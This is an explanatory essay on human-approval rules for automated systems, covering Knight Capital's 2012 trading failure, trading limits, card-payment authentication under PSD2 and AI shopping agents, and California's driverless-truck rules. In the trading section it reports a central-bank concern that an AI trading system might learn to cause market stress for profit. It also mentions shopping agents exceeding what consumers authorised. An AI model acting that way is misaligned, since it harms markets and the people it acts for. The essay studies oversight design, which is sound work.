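Knight Capital, an American broker, handled roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. At the end of July 2012 it installed new software for an upcoming New York Stock Exchange program. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a setting that had once switched on that old code. Knight had also moved the part of the old code that counted shares already bought or sold, so the eighth server could not detect when it had filled an order.

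When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on August 1, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, it sent millions of orders to fill 212 small customer orders, and made over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million.

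Knight's staff could have stopped the system at any time. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no written instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system. Technicians tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old code on those servers then started sending orders too.

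If the loss had built up evenly, it would have grown by about $10 million a minute. An alert after five seconds, followed by a minute for someone to react, would have kept it to around $11 million. An automatic limit would have been faster still. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

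People had better chances to help before trading began. Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails that morning with an error message about the old code, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that a second technician could have found the missed server by checking the installation. Such a check might have taken an hour, and it is the kind of approval that the European regulation now requires.

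The requirement that a human answer for the controls did little good. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive had signed the yearly certificate without noticing that it was worded wrongly. It stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls themselves complied. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. The firm's own loss was 38 times as large. Trading firms therefore have a strong reason to want working limits and a stop button even if the law doesn't require them, which probably helps these rules survive. The incentive isn't perfect, because a firm's errors can also harm other traders. In 37 companies' shares, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%, and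 some other traders got worse prices as a result.

### Moving the computers

A trading program is easy to copy to a computer in another country, but the copy won't win many races from there, because light travels only about 16 kilometres through optical fibre in 79 microseconds. A firm that wants to compete for shares on the London Stock Exchange needs its computers close to the exchange's own, so firms pay for space in the same building.

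The rules also apply to orders from abroad. An investment fund in Singapore that sends orders to an American exchange through an American broker must stay within the broker's limits, because Rule 15c3-5 covers any customer to whom a broker gives access. The European regulation treats clients with direct electronic access in the same way. Both therefore work much like conditions for entering the market. Britain carried the European regulation into its own law when it left the EU, so firms could not avoid it by choosing London over Frankfurt.

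Before MiFID II, three European countries tried national rules on high-speed trading. None required people to approve orders, and the rules differed in which firms they covered. In August 2012 France began to tax firms that cancelled or changed most of their orders within half a second. The tax applied only to firms operating in France and raised almost nothing in its first years, because the firms that traded French shares at high speed were mostly in London and elsewhere abroad. Italy introduced a similar tax in 2013 but applied it to orders on Italian markets, wherever the firm was. The same year, Germany passed a law that required high-speed traders on its exchanges, including those trading from abroad, to get a licence and to label orders generated by an algorithm.

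It is hard to tell whether any of these rules drove trading away, because France and Italy introduced general taxes on share purchases at about the same time, and those taxes alone could explain a fall in trading. Most of the firms were already outside France, so the French case doesn't show relocation, but it does show that a rule based on a firm's location achieves little when the firms are elsewhere. MiFID II later applied licensing and labelling across the EU, which removed most of the reason to choose one member country over another.

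### Slower exchanges beside faster ones

Orders can move more easily than firms. Aquilina and colleagues counted 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues in the United States, all trading the same shares, and a broker can choose among them for every order. If brokers always chose the fastest venue, an exchange that deliberately slowed its customers down would soon lose them all.

IEX, which became a US exchange in June 2016, uses a coil of optical fibre to delay incoming orders by 350 microseconds. The delay gives the exchange time to update certain orders when prices change elsewhere, before a fast trader can take advantage of the old price. By IEX's own figures, it handled 4.3% of all US share trading in the third quarter of 2026 and 8.6% of trading on exchanges. Its share of all trading grew by more than 70% between 2024 and the first half of 2026. IEX's *Closing Time* (2026) reports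 that the exchange ranks third among exchanges in the last ten minutes of the day, with 10% of exchange volume in the shares of individual companies priced at a dollar or more. IEX publishes these numbers to attract business and chooses flattering ones, but an exchange with a delay has still grown alongside faster rivals.

American law may have helped. Under Rule 611, which dates from 2005, a venue must satisfy any better "protected" price on another exchange before trading at a worse one, as WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) explains. In 2016 the SEC decided that a delay as short as IEX's did not disqualify an exchange's prices from protection, so faster venues could not ignore them.

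That support may soon disappear. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 611, which would also eliminate the category of protected prices, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026). Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026) reports that the changes could come in early 2027. They would test more fairly whether a slower exchange can survive without the rule's support. IEX could lose business, because its trading at publicly displayed prices, which Rule 611 protects, has grown more than fivefold since June 2024. But it also attracts many hidden orders, which the rule never protected.

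Canada offers some evidence of what might happen. In September 2015 the TSX Alpha exchange began delaying orders that take a posted price by a random one to three milliseconds. Firms that only post prices could avoid the delay. Because of the delay, Canadian regulators decided not to protect Alpha's prices, yet the exchange stayed in business. The delay may have helped it at the expense of others. In 2017, Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found that fast market makers could see a large order arrive at other exchanges and withdraw their offers on Alpha before the rest of the order got there. In 2018, Lisa Anderson and colleagues at the Bank of Canada found no effect on trading costs across the whole market.

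Exchanges could end the races more thoroughly by collecting orders for a short time and matching them all at once at a single price. An order that arrived a microsecond earlier would then have no advantage over the others in its batch. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design like this would cut investors' trading costs (the part that goes to those who post prices) by 17%. They point out that firms earning billions from the races have good reason to keep the present system.

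Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every five seconds until March 2020, when it moved to continuous trading during the day and kept batches for the opening and the close. The exchange wanted to match the practice of other major markets, make trading more efficient and offer more types of order. No rival exchange in Taiwan traded the same shares, so it wasn't losing business to a faster local competitor. It seems more likely that the exchange wanted to suit investors who were used to continuous trading. That is also competitive pressure, though fairly weak, given how long the batches had lasted.

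None of these delays is long enough for a person to approve each order. IEX's delay is about 1/700 of human reaction time, and Taiwan's five seconds would allow a glance at an order but not a review. An exchange that wanted people to approve every order would need batches several minutes apart, and none of these examples shows that such an exchange could keep its business.

### AI agents that trade

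The argument from speed doesn't apply to every kind of AI. An agent built on a language model often takes a second or more to respond, which is far too slow for the races in London. If it makes ten trades a day, a person can review them all in 20 minutes. At $100 an hour, the review costs about $33 a day, and nothing about the market prevents it.

Keeping people in control is harder when an agent writes or adjusts the high-speed programs. The European regulation requires someone to authorise every substantial update, which is easy if a firm updates its program once a month. If an agent finds an improvement every ten minutes and a person needs an hour to check each one, the firm has to hire more reviewers, delay the improvements or argue that they aren't substantial. Regulators moved human sign-off from the order to the program, and it would then hold up trading there instead.

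Regulators have so far been cautious. FINRA's oversight report for 2026 lists agents that act without human approval among the risks of AI, and suggests but does not require that firms consider where to keep a person involved. In Britain, the FCA's 2026 Mills Review looked at AI in retail finance, which is much slower than high-speed trading. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) quotes the review's concern that delegation to AI could leave nobody able to exercise "meaningful human control", or leave the regulator unable to identify who is responsible. British rules already make senior managers personally responsible for what happens in their area, but the review left liability for an AI system's own actions to later reform.

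Reed and colleagues doubt that this kind of responsibility can work if managers can neither foresee nor control what an agent will do. They would place technical limits on what it can do, and give human reviewers live access to its records and possibly the authority to suspend it. Trading firms already have most of this through pre-trade limits and kill functions. An agent that chooses its own strategy could still do damage within its limits, but they cap what it can lose even if no one understands its reasoning.

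Limits on each firm are less useful when many firms make the same mistake. Reed and colleagues warn that agents trained on similar data could all start selling at once without agreeing to. Their claim that people act alike only intentionally is too strong, since investors have panicked together for centuries, but agents could do it much faster. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised another possibility, that a trading system might learn that it profits from market stress and act to cause it. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has called for AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026.

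A firm's stop button offers little protection here, because every firm may be behaving normally. But exchanges can halt trading for everyone. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index automatically stops all US share trading for 15 minutes. The pause doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time, and it gives people at every firm a chance to decide whether to switch their programs back on.

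## Card payments: Europe's rule that the customer must approve

Since September 2019, the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) has required customers to approve many electronic payments, under a rule called strong customer authentication. A shopper can wait several seconds for this approval, a delay that would be far too long for a share trader. Firms don't have to pay reviewers because customers do the approving, but the rule costs firms money when customers fail the check or give up.

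No other rule requiring human approval has been tried at this scale with such detailed records. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank collect the figures from banks across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). According to their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, people made about 111 billion payments in 2024 with cards issued there, and authenticated about 40% of the electronic ones.

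### Two proofs of identity

To authenticate a payment, the customer must supply at least two of three kinds of proof: something only they know, such as a PIN; something only they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The proofs must be independent, so that a thief who gets one doesn't automatically get the other. In a shop, a card and its PIN are enough. Online, the bank's app usually shows the customer the amount and the shop's name, and the customer approves the payment with a fingerprint or a face scan.

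Each online approval covers only one purchase. The bank creates a code specific to the amount and payee, so a criminal who intercepts it can't use it to send a larger sum somewhere else. This is called dynamic linking, and it causes most of the difficulty with AI shopping agents.

Most card payments go through without this approval. The table lists the main reasons the law allows for this, with the fraud rates that the EBA and ECB report for the second half of 2024.

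| Reason for skipping approval | Main condition | Fraud as a share of payment value |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless payment in a shop | Up to €50, with a check after €150 or five payments in a row | Below 0.01% |
| Small online payment | Up to €30, with a check after €100 or five payments in a row | 0.11% |
| Low measured risk (online) | Up to €500, if the payment provider's fraud rate is low enough | 0.08% |
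| Recurring payment (online) | Same amount to the same payee, after the customer approved the first | 0.13% |
| Merchant-initiated payment (online) | The customer agreed in advance and takes no part in the payment | 0.12% |
| Trusted payee (online) | The customer has put the payee on an approved list | 0.02% |

The low-risk exemption resembles the dispatch firm's policy of reviewing only its riskiest decisions. Software compares each payment with the customer's usual behaviour and looks for signs of known scams. A provider may use the exemption for card payments up to €100 if its fraud rate on such payments is no more than 0.13%, but for payments up to €500 the rate must be no more than 0.01%. Providers that keep fraud down can therefore offer shops a faster checkout. A provider that uses an exemption is also liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorised, which discourages careless use.

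Because of these exceptions, customers authenticated 64% of card spending in 2024 but only 40% of card payments. They have to approve larger purchases more often, while someone who buys a coffee with a contactless card doesn't notice the rule.

### Lost sales and lost time

The official statistics cover payments that went through, so they don't show how many customers gave up at the checkout. Much of the evidence on abandoned purchases comes from companies that sell payment services. In 2019 the research firm 451 Research forecast that the rule would cost Europe's online economy €57 billion in its first year. The payment company Stripe, which commissioned the forecast, sells software that helps shops handle the checks and claim exemptions. The forecast never got a fair test, because many banks and shops weren't ready and regulators postponed enforcement for online card payments until the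 end of 2020 in the EU and March 2022 in Britain.

A 2023 study for the European Commission by the consultancy VVA and the think tank CEPS has less commercial interest behind it. It estimated that the checks cost about €5 billion to introduce and caused about €33.5 billion worth of transactions to fail. It also estimated that they reduced fraud by around €0.9 billion a year.

The loss from a failed transaction is smaller than its value, because the shop keeps the goods and the customer may try again or buy them elsewhere. If shops earned a 10% margin and every one of those sales was lost for good, the lost profit would be about €3.4 billion, or less than four years of the estimated fraud savings. Failures should also become rarer as customers install their bank's app and get used to it.

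There is little independent evidence on how many seconds the check adds. Visa has advertised that the current version of 3-D Secure, the system that card networks use for online checks, cuts checkout time by 85% and abandoned purchases by 70%. But Visa helps run that system, and its figures compare the new version with the notoriously clumsy old one. They don't show how much slower a purchase is with a check than without one.

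### Fraud with and without approval

In the EEA in 2024, card payments made without authentication had twice the fraud rate of those made with it, by both value and number of payments. The true effect of authentication may be larger, since banks exempt the payments that look safest.

Fraud rates can also be compared across the EEA's border, because the law requires authentication only when the customer's bank and the shop's payment provider are both inside the EEA. A customer in Lyon can use the same card to buy from a shop in Milan and a shop in Miami, and only the first purchase falls under the rule. The EBA and ECB found that the fraud rate on card payments to recipients outside the EEA was 17 times the rate on payments within a single country. The EBA presents this as support for the rule in its press release (EBA 2025).

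The rule can't account for all of that difference. Payments abroad are more often made online, where the fraud rate was 13 times the rate in shops. If a quarter of domestic spending and all foreign spending were online, the average rates for online and shop payments (0.091% and 0.007%) would make the foreign fraud rate about three times the domestic one, even if borders made no difference. Fraud is also higher on payments between EEA countries than on payments within a single country, although the rule covers both, possibly because banks in different countries are worse at cooperating against criminals.

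Payments to shops outside the EEA had a high fraud rate even when they were authenticated, so comparing payments on the same side of the border is more informative. Among payments that left the EEA, the fraud rate by value was three times as high without authentication as with it. Foreign shops that choose to authenticate may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

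Some of the difference may also be due to fraud moving elsewhere, because thieves with stolen card numbers will try them where the customer doesn't have to approve the payment. If so, the comparison overstates the rule's benefit to cardholders as a whole, since some of the fraud it prevents in Europe still happens to cardholders elsewhere. The figures begin in 2022, when the rule was already in force, so they can't show how total fraud changed when it was introduced.

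### When criminals get the customer to approve

Bank transfers show the limits of customer approval more clearly. Customers authenticated 77% of them by value in 2024, yet authenticated transfers had a higher fraud rate than exempt ones. Banks tend to ask for approval on larger and riskier transfers, and many exempt transfers go between a customer's own accounts, so the higher rate doesn't mean that approval causes fraud.

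But criminals who can't get past the check can phone the customer, pretend to be the bank and talk them into approving the payment. Tricks of this kind made up 74% of transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. Customers bore about 85% of all losses from transfer fraud. The EBA and ECB suspect that some banks treat any authenticated payment as one the customer authorised. If they do, the approval step meant to protect customers makes it harder for them to get their money back.

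Among online card payments, such manipulation accounted for only about 9% of fraud by value. The main problem was stolen card details, and a second proof of identity works well against their use.

Applying the earlier break-even test to a single card payment suggests why the exemptions are so broad. Suppose that approval halves the expected fraud on a €100 online purchase from 12 cents to 6. If approving takes 24 seconds and the customer's time is worth €15 an hour, that costs 10 cents. If the shop makes €20 on the sale and loses one customer in 333 to the check, that costs another 6 cents. Approval then costs 16 cents and saves 6. For a purchase ten times as risky, it would save 60 cents, well above its cost. This understates the benefit somewhat, because there would be more fraud if criminals knew that nobody checked.

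### Purchases by AI agents

The exemptions suit people who shop for themselves. AI agents now do some shopping, and they make larger purchases than the small-payment exemption covers. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that shopping was the most common use of Meta's agent, Muse, and that purchases averaged over $200. About 10 million people in the United States downloaded the app in 40 days.

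An agent can fill a basket and then ask the customer to approve the payment. This satisfies the European rule and keeps the customer in charge, but it makes the agent less useful. Suppose a customer asks the agent to buy a certain pair of running shoes if the price falls below €100, and a shop cuts it to €95 at three in the morning. The shoes may sell out before the customer wakes up and approves the payment.

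The customer could instead give a standing mandate, permission in advance to buy within set limits. This conflicts with dynamic linking because nobody knows which shop will get the money, or exactly how much, when the customer gives the mandate, so there is no particular payment to approve. The customer could hand the agent a password and control of the phone, but then the two proofs would no longer show that a person had approved anything.

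Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that an agent's purchase can't be treated as merchant-initiated, like a gym's monthly charge, under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation, which will replace much of PSD2. The customer, not the merchant, triggers the payment by telling the agent to buy something. A merchant-initiated payment also requires a mandate given to the merchant, whereas a shopping mandate usually goes to the agent. The card industry's message format has a label for agents' purchases, but Berryman points out that it records only what the sender claims the payment is.

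Customers could still give an individual merchant a standing mandate and authenticate once, when they set it up. That would work for a weekly grocery order but not for an agent that compares prices at fifty shops. The low-risk exemption could also still apply, although risk-scoring software may flag an agent's purchases as fraud if it buys at odd hours from unfamiliar shops.

Banks also need to know what the customer agreed to. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) describes the problem in the United States, where a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, is developing a way to share that information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). With such a record, a bank could automatically check each purchase against the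 customer's limits, much as a broker's software checks orders, but European law would first have to accept the mandate as approval.

A mandate with tight limits could protect some people better than repeated requests for approval. In Anthropic's test of its programming agent, people refused fewer dangerous commands as they received more requests, and a customer who gets ten payment requests a day may stop reading them. But a loose mandate could let an agent waste a lot of money before the customer notices.

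### The law at the end of 2026

PSD2 still governs these payments in the EU. Its replacement is nearly finished. Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, note that the agreed text still requires more than one proof of identity. The text also covers cases where a merchant or another company carries out the check. That might let an agent's maker run the approval screen, but a person would still have to approve the payment.

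The EU's member governments adopted the regulation's text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, as Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) records. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably not before late 2028.

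The new rules respond to manipulation partly by slowing approval. Customers will be able to set their own spending limits, and an increase made through an app or by phone will normally take effect only after four hours. A fraudster who talks someone into raising a limit then can't empty the account during the same call. Banks will also have to refund consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank, unless the consumer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud.

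Britain kept the two-factor rule when it left the EU, but has begun to loosen the details. Since March 2026 British banks have been able to set their own contactless payment limits, and the government wants the FCA to replace the detailed standards with more flexible ones. The guidance in PYMNTS's *FCA Warns Companies Against Unregulated Agentic Activity* (2026) is about which AI products may be offering regulated financial services, and doesn't give agents a general exemption from authentication.

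### Whether shops moved to escape the rule

The European figures show no sign that many shops moved their payments out of the EEA. Banks must give a reason for each card payment that skips authentication, and one category covers payments outside the rule, including those to shops whose payment provider is outside the EEA. If many shops had moved, this category should have grown, but it shrank from 31% of unauthenticated online card payments in early 2022 to 25% in late 2024. This trend would not capture shops that left before 2022.

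The shop couldn't avoid the rule by moving its head office, because the rule depends on where the customer's bank and the shop's payment provider are. The customer's bank is nearly always in the country where the customer lives, so the shop can only switch its own provider to one outside the EEA. The card networks restrict this, and the customer's bank may still refuse an unauthenticated payment that looks suspicious.

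Selling to EEA customers from Britain also costs more. When someone uses an EEA debit card to buy online from a British shop, the customer's bank receives a fee, which Visa and Mastercard raised from 0.2% to 1.15% after Brexit. A shop with €10 million of such sales a year would pay an extra €95,000. If authentication lost it 3% of those sales and its margin was 20%, it would lose €60,000 in profit, so it would do better to keep the checks. If it lost 5% of sales, it would lose €100,000 in profit and might be tempted to avoid the checks.

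Uber avoided a similar rule in India until the central bank intervened. The bank had required a second proof of identity for online card payments since 2009, but Uber let Indian passengers pay without one by sending the payments through a company abroad. In August 2014 the central bank ordered that purchases made in India with Indian cards go through a bank in India, and by the end of the year Uber had switched to a prepaid wallet. The central bank could stop the practice because the passengers, their banks and the taxis were all in India.

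The new European regulation has a similar reach. PwC's *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* advises that firms outside the EU must comply if they offer covered payment services into the EEA. The regulation will also apply directly in every member state, as PwC Legal notes, so firms will have less to gain from choosing one EU country over another.

Firms have had more success avoiding the check without moving abroad. Many use the exemptions as the law intends, but some may be misclassifying payments. The EBA and ECB consider the share of payments that banks report as outside the rule suspiciously high, and want to investigate whether firms are applying the rule correctly. AI agents could make this worse if their purchases are labelled as merchant-initiated when they reach banks, since a false label costs far less than moving abroad.

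## Driverless trucks: California, Texas and the human in the cab

A shop can send its card payments through another country, but a truck carrying tomatoes from Fresno to Los Angeles has to use California's roads. For about a decade, the state kept heavy self-driving trucks off those roads, even with a driver at the wheel, while Texas came to let them run with nobody inside. California opened its roads to them in April 2026. Competition played some part in that, but the stricter state didn't simply give way to the laxer one, because Texas was tightening its own rules at about the same time.

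### A ban on the truck and a rule about the driver

A 2012 law put California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in charge of self-driving vehicles. The department's rules banned vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from driving themselves on public roads, even with a person at the wheel. This covered full-size trucks, which can weigh 80,000 pounds. Requiring a person in the cab would have been less strict, because companies could still have tested their trucks or even hauled freight with them.

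In September 2023, California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 316, a bill sponsored by the Teamsters union that would have kept human safety drivers in heavy self-driving trucks for at least five years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023), 105 legislators voted for it and six against, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which StateScoop quotes, he called the bill unnecessary because "existing law provides sufficient authority" to regulate the trucks. The bill had passed with well over the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the legislature hasn't overridden a governor since around 1980.

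The industry had called the bill a ban. Its author, Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, called that a "disheartening mischaracterization". She was right about the wording, because the DMV already had a ban and her bill would have limited what could replace it.

She tried again in 2024 with Assembly Bill 2286, which would have required a human operator on board until at least 2030 (Land Line, *California governor again rejects limitation on autonomous trucks*, 2024). Newsom vetoed the bill, this time mentioning that 35 jurisdictions, including Texas, Arizona and Nevada, had authorised testing of heavy self-driving vehicles, and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them (*AB 2286 Veto Message*, 2024). He added that the DMV was already drafting rules for trucks and that his suggested amendments to the bill "were unfortunately not accepted".

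### People's role under the new rules

The California DMV adopted its final rules on April 28, 2026. They still require a person in the cab at first, but a company can qualify to operate without one. The mileages in the table come from the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

| Stage | Person in the cab | Miles needed before the next stage | What people do |
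|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Yes | 500,000 | Watch the road, the truck and the software, and take over at once if necessary |
| Driverless testing | No | 500,000 | Help the truck, or drive it, from a distance |
| Commercial deployment | No | None | Help the truck, or drive it, from a distance |

Companies can do most of this testing outside California. According to the law firm Covington, only 200,000 of the million miles have to be driven in the state, 100,000 at each stage. A company with five trucks, each covering 400 miles a day, could finish one stage's California miles in 50 days. It would also have to submit a "safety case", a document that describes how the truck works and gives evidence on at least 14 safety topics. The DMV can refuse a permit if the evidence doesn't satisfy it, and can revoke one later.

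Assembly Bill 2286 would have kept a human driver in the cab until 2030, however well the trucks performed. Under the DMV's rules, when the driver can leave depends on the company's own testing. The rules also limit the cost. Paying a driver for 500,000 miles at the average American trucker's wage costs about $514,000, and a company pays this once for the whole design, as a drug company pays once for approval.

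The rules for trucks with no one in the cab distinguish remote drivers, who steer and brake from a distance, from remote assistants, who advise the software in situations it can't handle, and require training for both. A company must also answer calls from the police or fire service within 30 seconds, so it has to keep enough remote staff free to do so. Local emergency officials can close an area to self-driving vehicles, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

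In August 2026 the DMV gave its first heavy-truck permits to Aurora, based in Pittsburgh, and Kodiak, based in Mountain View, California. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that a safety driver must stay behind the wheel and that Kodiak was running a handful of trucks, mostly around its office. The permits cover only the first stage, so the self-driving trucks now on California's roads under the new rules still have a person in the cab.

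### What the driver costs

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), a trucking industry research group, put the average cost of running a truck in 2025 at $2.336 a mile, the highest in its yearly figures (ATRI, 2026). Wages made up $0.818 of this and benefits $0.210, according to Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026). The driver therefore cost $1.028 a mile, or 44% of the total. At 55 miles an hour, that is about $57 per hour of driving.

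A company that removes the driver saves the $1.028 but takes on other costs. The next table compares the cost of a 1,000-mile trip. The left column uses ATRI's averages. The three added costs in the right column are assumptions: sensors and computers cost $100,000 and last 500,000 miles, a remote worker at $50 an hour looks after ten trucks, and inspections, roadside help and local drivers at each end add 15 cents a mile.

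| Cost of a 1,000-mile trip | With a driver | Without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay and benefits | $1,028 | $0 |
| Fuel, truck, repairs and everything else | $1,308 | $1,308 |
| Sensors and computers | $0 | $200 |
| Remote staff | $0 | $91 |
| Inspections, roadside help, local drivers | $0 | $150 |
| Total | $2,336 | $1,749 |

On these assumptions the trip costs $587 less, a saving of 25%. The haulage company won't keep all of it, because the software's developer will want a fee. A fee of 59 cents a mile would use up the whole saving.

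The driverless truck also arrives sooner. Federal rules let a driver spend at most 11 hours at the wheel before taking 10 hours off. At 55 miles an hour, 1,000 miles takes 18.2 hours of driving, so a driver needs one 10-hour rest and arrives after 28.2 hours at the earliest. A truck that needs no rest arrives after 18.2 hours plus any stops for fuel. If a truck and trailer cost $200 a day to own, the ten hours saved are worth about $83, though they may be worth much more to a customer shipping perishable goods such as strawberries.

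Haulage companies can already pay to avoid stopping for a driver's rest. They can send two drivers who take turns, which means paying both, or have a fresh driver take over halfway. Shorter routes don't require the stop. Dallas to Houston, for example, is about 240 miles and takes less than four and a half hours, so a driverless truck saves time there only by working through the night.

Requiring a person in the cab would remove nearly all of these savings. The company would pay for both the driver and the sensors, so the 1,000-mile trip would cost $2,536, or 45% more than with an empty cab. It would also take 28.2 hours, because a person who has to be ready to take over can't be asleep. StateScoop wrote that the 2023 bill would have "effectively banned" the trucks from operating as designed, which is a fair description of its economic effect, even though Aguiar-Curry was right about the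 law. Companies could still have tested their trucks under her bill, but they would have had little reason to haul freight with them.

### What a person in the cab might prevent

Whether a safety driver is worth the money depends on how safe the truck is without one. In 2023 about 5,500 people died in American crashes involving large trucks, which drove roughly 330 billion miles, or one death for every 60 million miles. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at about $13 million. If self-driving trucks were as dangerous as human-driven ones, even a safety driver who prevented every death would be worth only about 22 cents a mile. Including injuries and damage could double or triple that figure, but it would still be less than the $1.03 a mile that the driver costs.

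By this calculation, a safety driver is worth the cost only while the software is considerably worse than a human driver, or while nobody knows how good it is. Both are likely early in testing, which is a reasonable argument for the DMV's stages, but it doesn't establish whether 500,000 miles is enough. At the average rate for large trucks, a company would expect one death every 60 million miles, so a single stage without one provides very little evidence about the risk of fatal crashes. The DMV has to rely on the safety case and on smaller failures, such as hard braking, which companies must report.

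Safety drivers also miss hazards. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The software had been driving well enough to make watching it dull. Employers have the same problem with people who check a reliable AI system's decisions.

Companies sometimes keep a person in the cab even when no law requires it. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer, who didn't drive, in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked it to. Texas didn't require an observer, but PACCAR had its own reputation and liability to consider.

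### What moved to Texas

Since 2017, Texas has allowed vehicles to drive themselves with nobody inside, and it bars cities from adding their own rules. California's ban pushed work to Texas. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that many companies based in California had to test their trucks in states such as Texas, which remains the centre of the industry. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* concludes that California lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona.

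Testing was easy to move because a developer can learn a lot on any long highway with good weather. Some jobs moved with it, including those of test drivers, mechanics and depot staff. But Kodiak kept its head office in Mountain View throughout the ban. The engineers could stay in California and send their software to trucks in Texas.

The ban gave ordinary freight no reason to leave California, because it didn't affect trucks with human drivers or make them more expensive. It kept California's shippers from using cheaper driverless trucks, but nobody offered those commercially anywhere until 2025. Since then the ban may have cost shippers some money, though driverless trucks still carry a tiny share of American freight.

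The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a late draft of the regulations, prohibits a vehicle from operating "in autonomous mode" on the state's public roads except as the rules permit. The rule depends on where a truck drives and binds a Texas company as much as one from Mountain View, so it works as a condition of market access. Companies can partly avoid it by having a person drive the truck to the state line with the software switched off, then get out and let it continue alone.

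Suppose California required a driver and the states to its east did not. Los Angeles to Dallas is about 1,430 miles, of which about 225 are in California. On the earlier assumptions, a truck that drove itself all the way would save $839. A company that used a driver as far as Arizona would give up $132 of this, plus the cost of a stop at the border. This would still be far cheaper than sending the goods through a port in another state. On a trip from Los Angeles to Sacramento, about 385 miles, the company would lose the entire saving of $226, because the whole route is in California.

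A rule in one state requiring a human in the cab would therefore protect the jobs of local drivers much better than those of cross-country drivers. It would give companies little reason to take freight elsewhere, because the cost per trip is fairly small and local deliveries, such as those to a supermarket in Sacramento, have to be made there.

### Why California changed its rules

Newsom's second veto message is the best evidence that rivalry between states mattered. In it, he points out that 35 jurisdictions allow something that only California prohibits, which suggests he was at least a little worried about the state being left behind. In its announcement, the DMV likewise describes the rules as "opening the California market" to driverless freight and supporting the industry's growth.

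Other facts fit this explanation less well. FreightWaves dates the start of work on the regulations to around 2014, before Texas passed its 2017 law. The DMV dealt with cars first and may always have planned to cover trucks later. Newsom's first veto relied on the DMV's existing powers. The timing also follows the technology quite closely, since a rule for trucks with nobody inside had little practical use before companies could build such trucks.

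California also stopped well short of matching Texas. FreightWaves quotes Ariel Wolf, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, contrasting California's permit system with the approach of at least 26 other states. California asked for a million miles of testing and a safety case, which suggests it was not loosening its rules simply to win business back.

Texas tightened its rules as California loosened its own. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires companies to get state authorisation to carry goods or passengers without a human driver. The requirement took effect in late May 2026, a month after California adopted its rules. A company must certify that its vehicles can obey traffic law and stop safely if the software fails, and it must give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The state can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Texas is still the easier place to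 operate because it doesn't require a person in the cab or a minimum number of test miles, but the difference between the two states has shrunk.

Lobbying for access to California probably explains more than the threat of leaving it. Trucking Dive quotes an executive of PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, on the importance of the state's ports and farm exports. Kodiak's spokesman looked forward to running trucks "coast-to-coast". These companies could test in Texas, but they needed California's permission to drive to the port of Los Angeles, so they had a strong reason to keep asking for it.

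Companies also got some of the details changed. The draft that Newsom described in 2024 confined heavy trucks to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles an hour. The final rules keep driverless trucks off local roads with limits of 25 or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places like depots and fuel stations. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department also dropped a plan to make companies submit every route, after they objected that updating the list would be a burden. These changes make the trucks more useful without changing the human's role at each stage.

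### The Teamsters' lawsuit

On August 5, 2026, the union's California branch sued in Alameda County to have the rules set aside, mostly on procedural grounds. California requires a full economic study of any regulation with costs or benefits above $50 million in its first year, and Teamsters California (2026) argues that the DMV avoided this study by underestimating the rules' economic effects. The union also argues that the department failed to consider the danger to other drivers.

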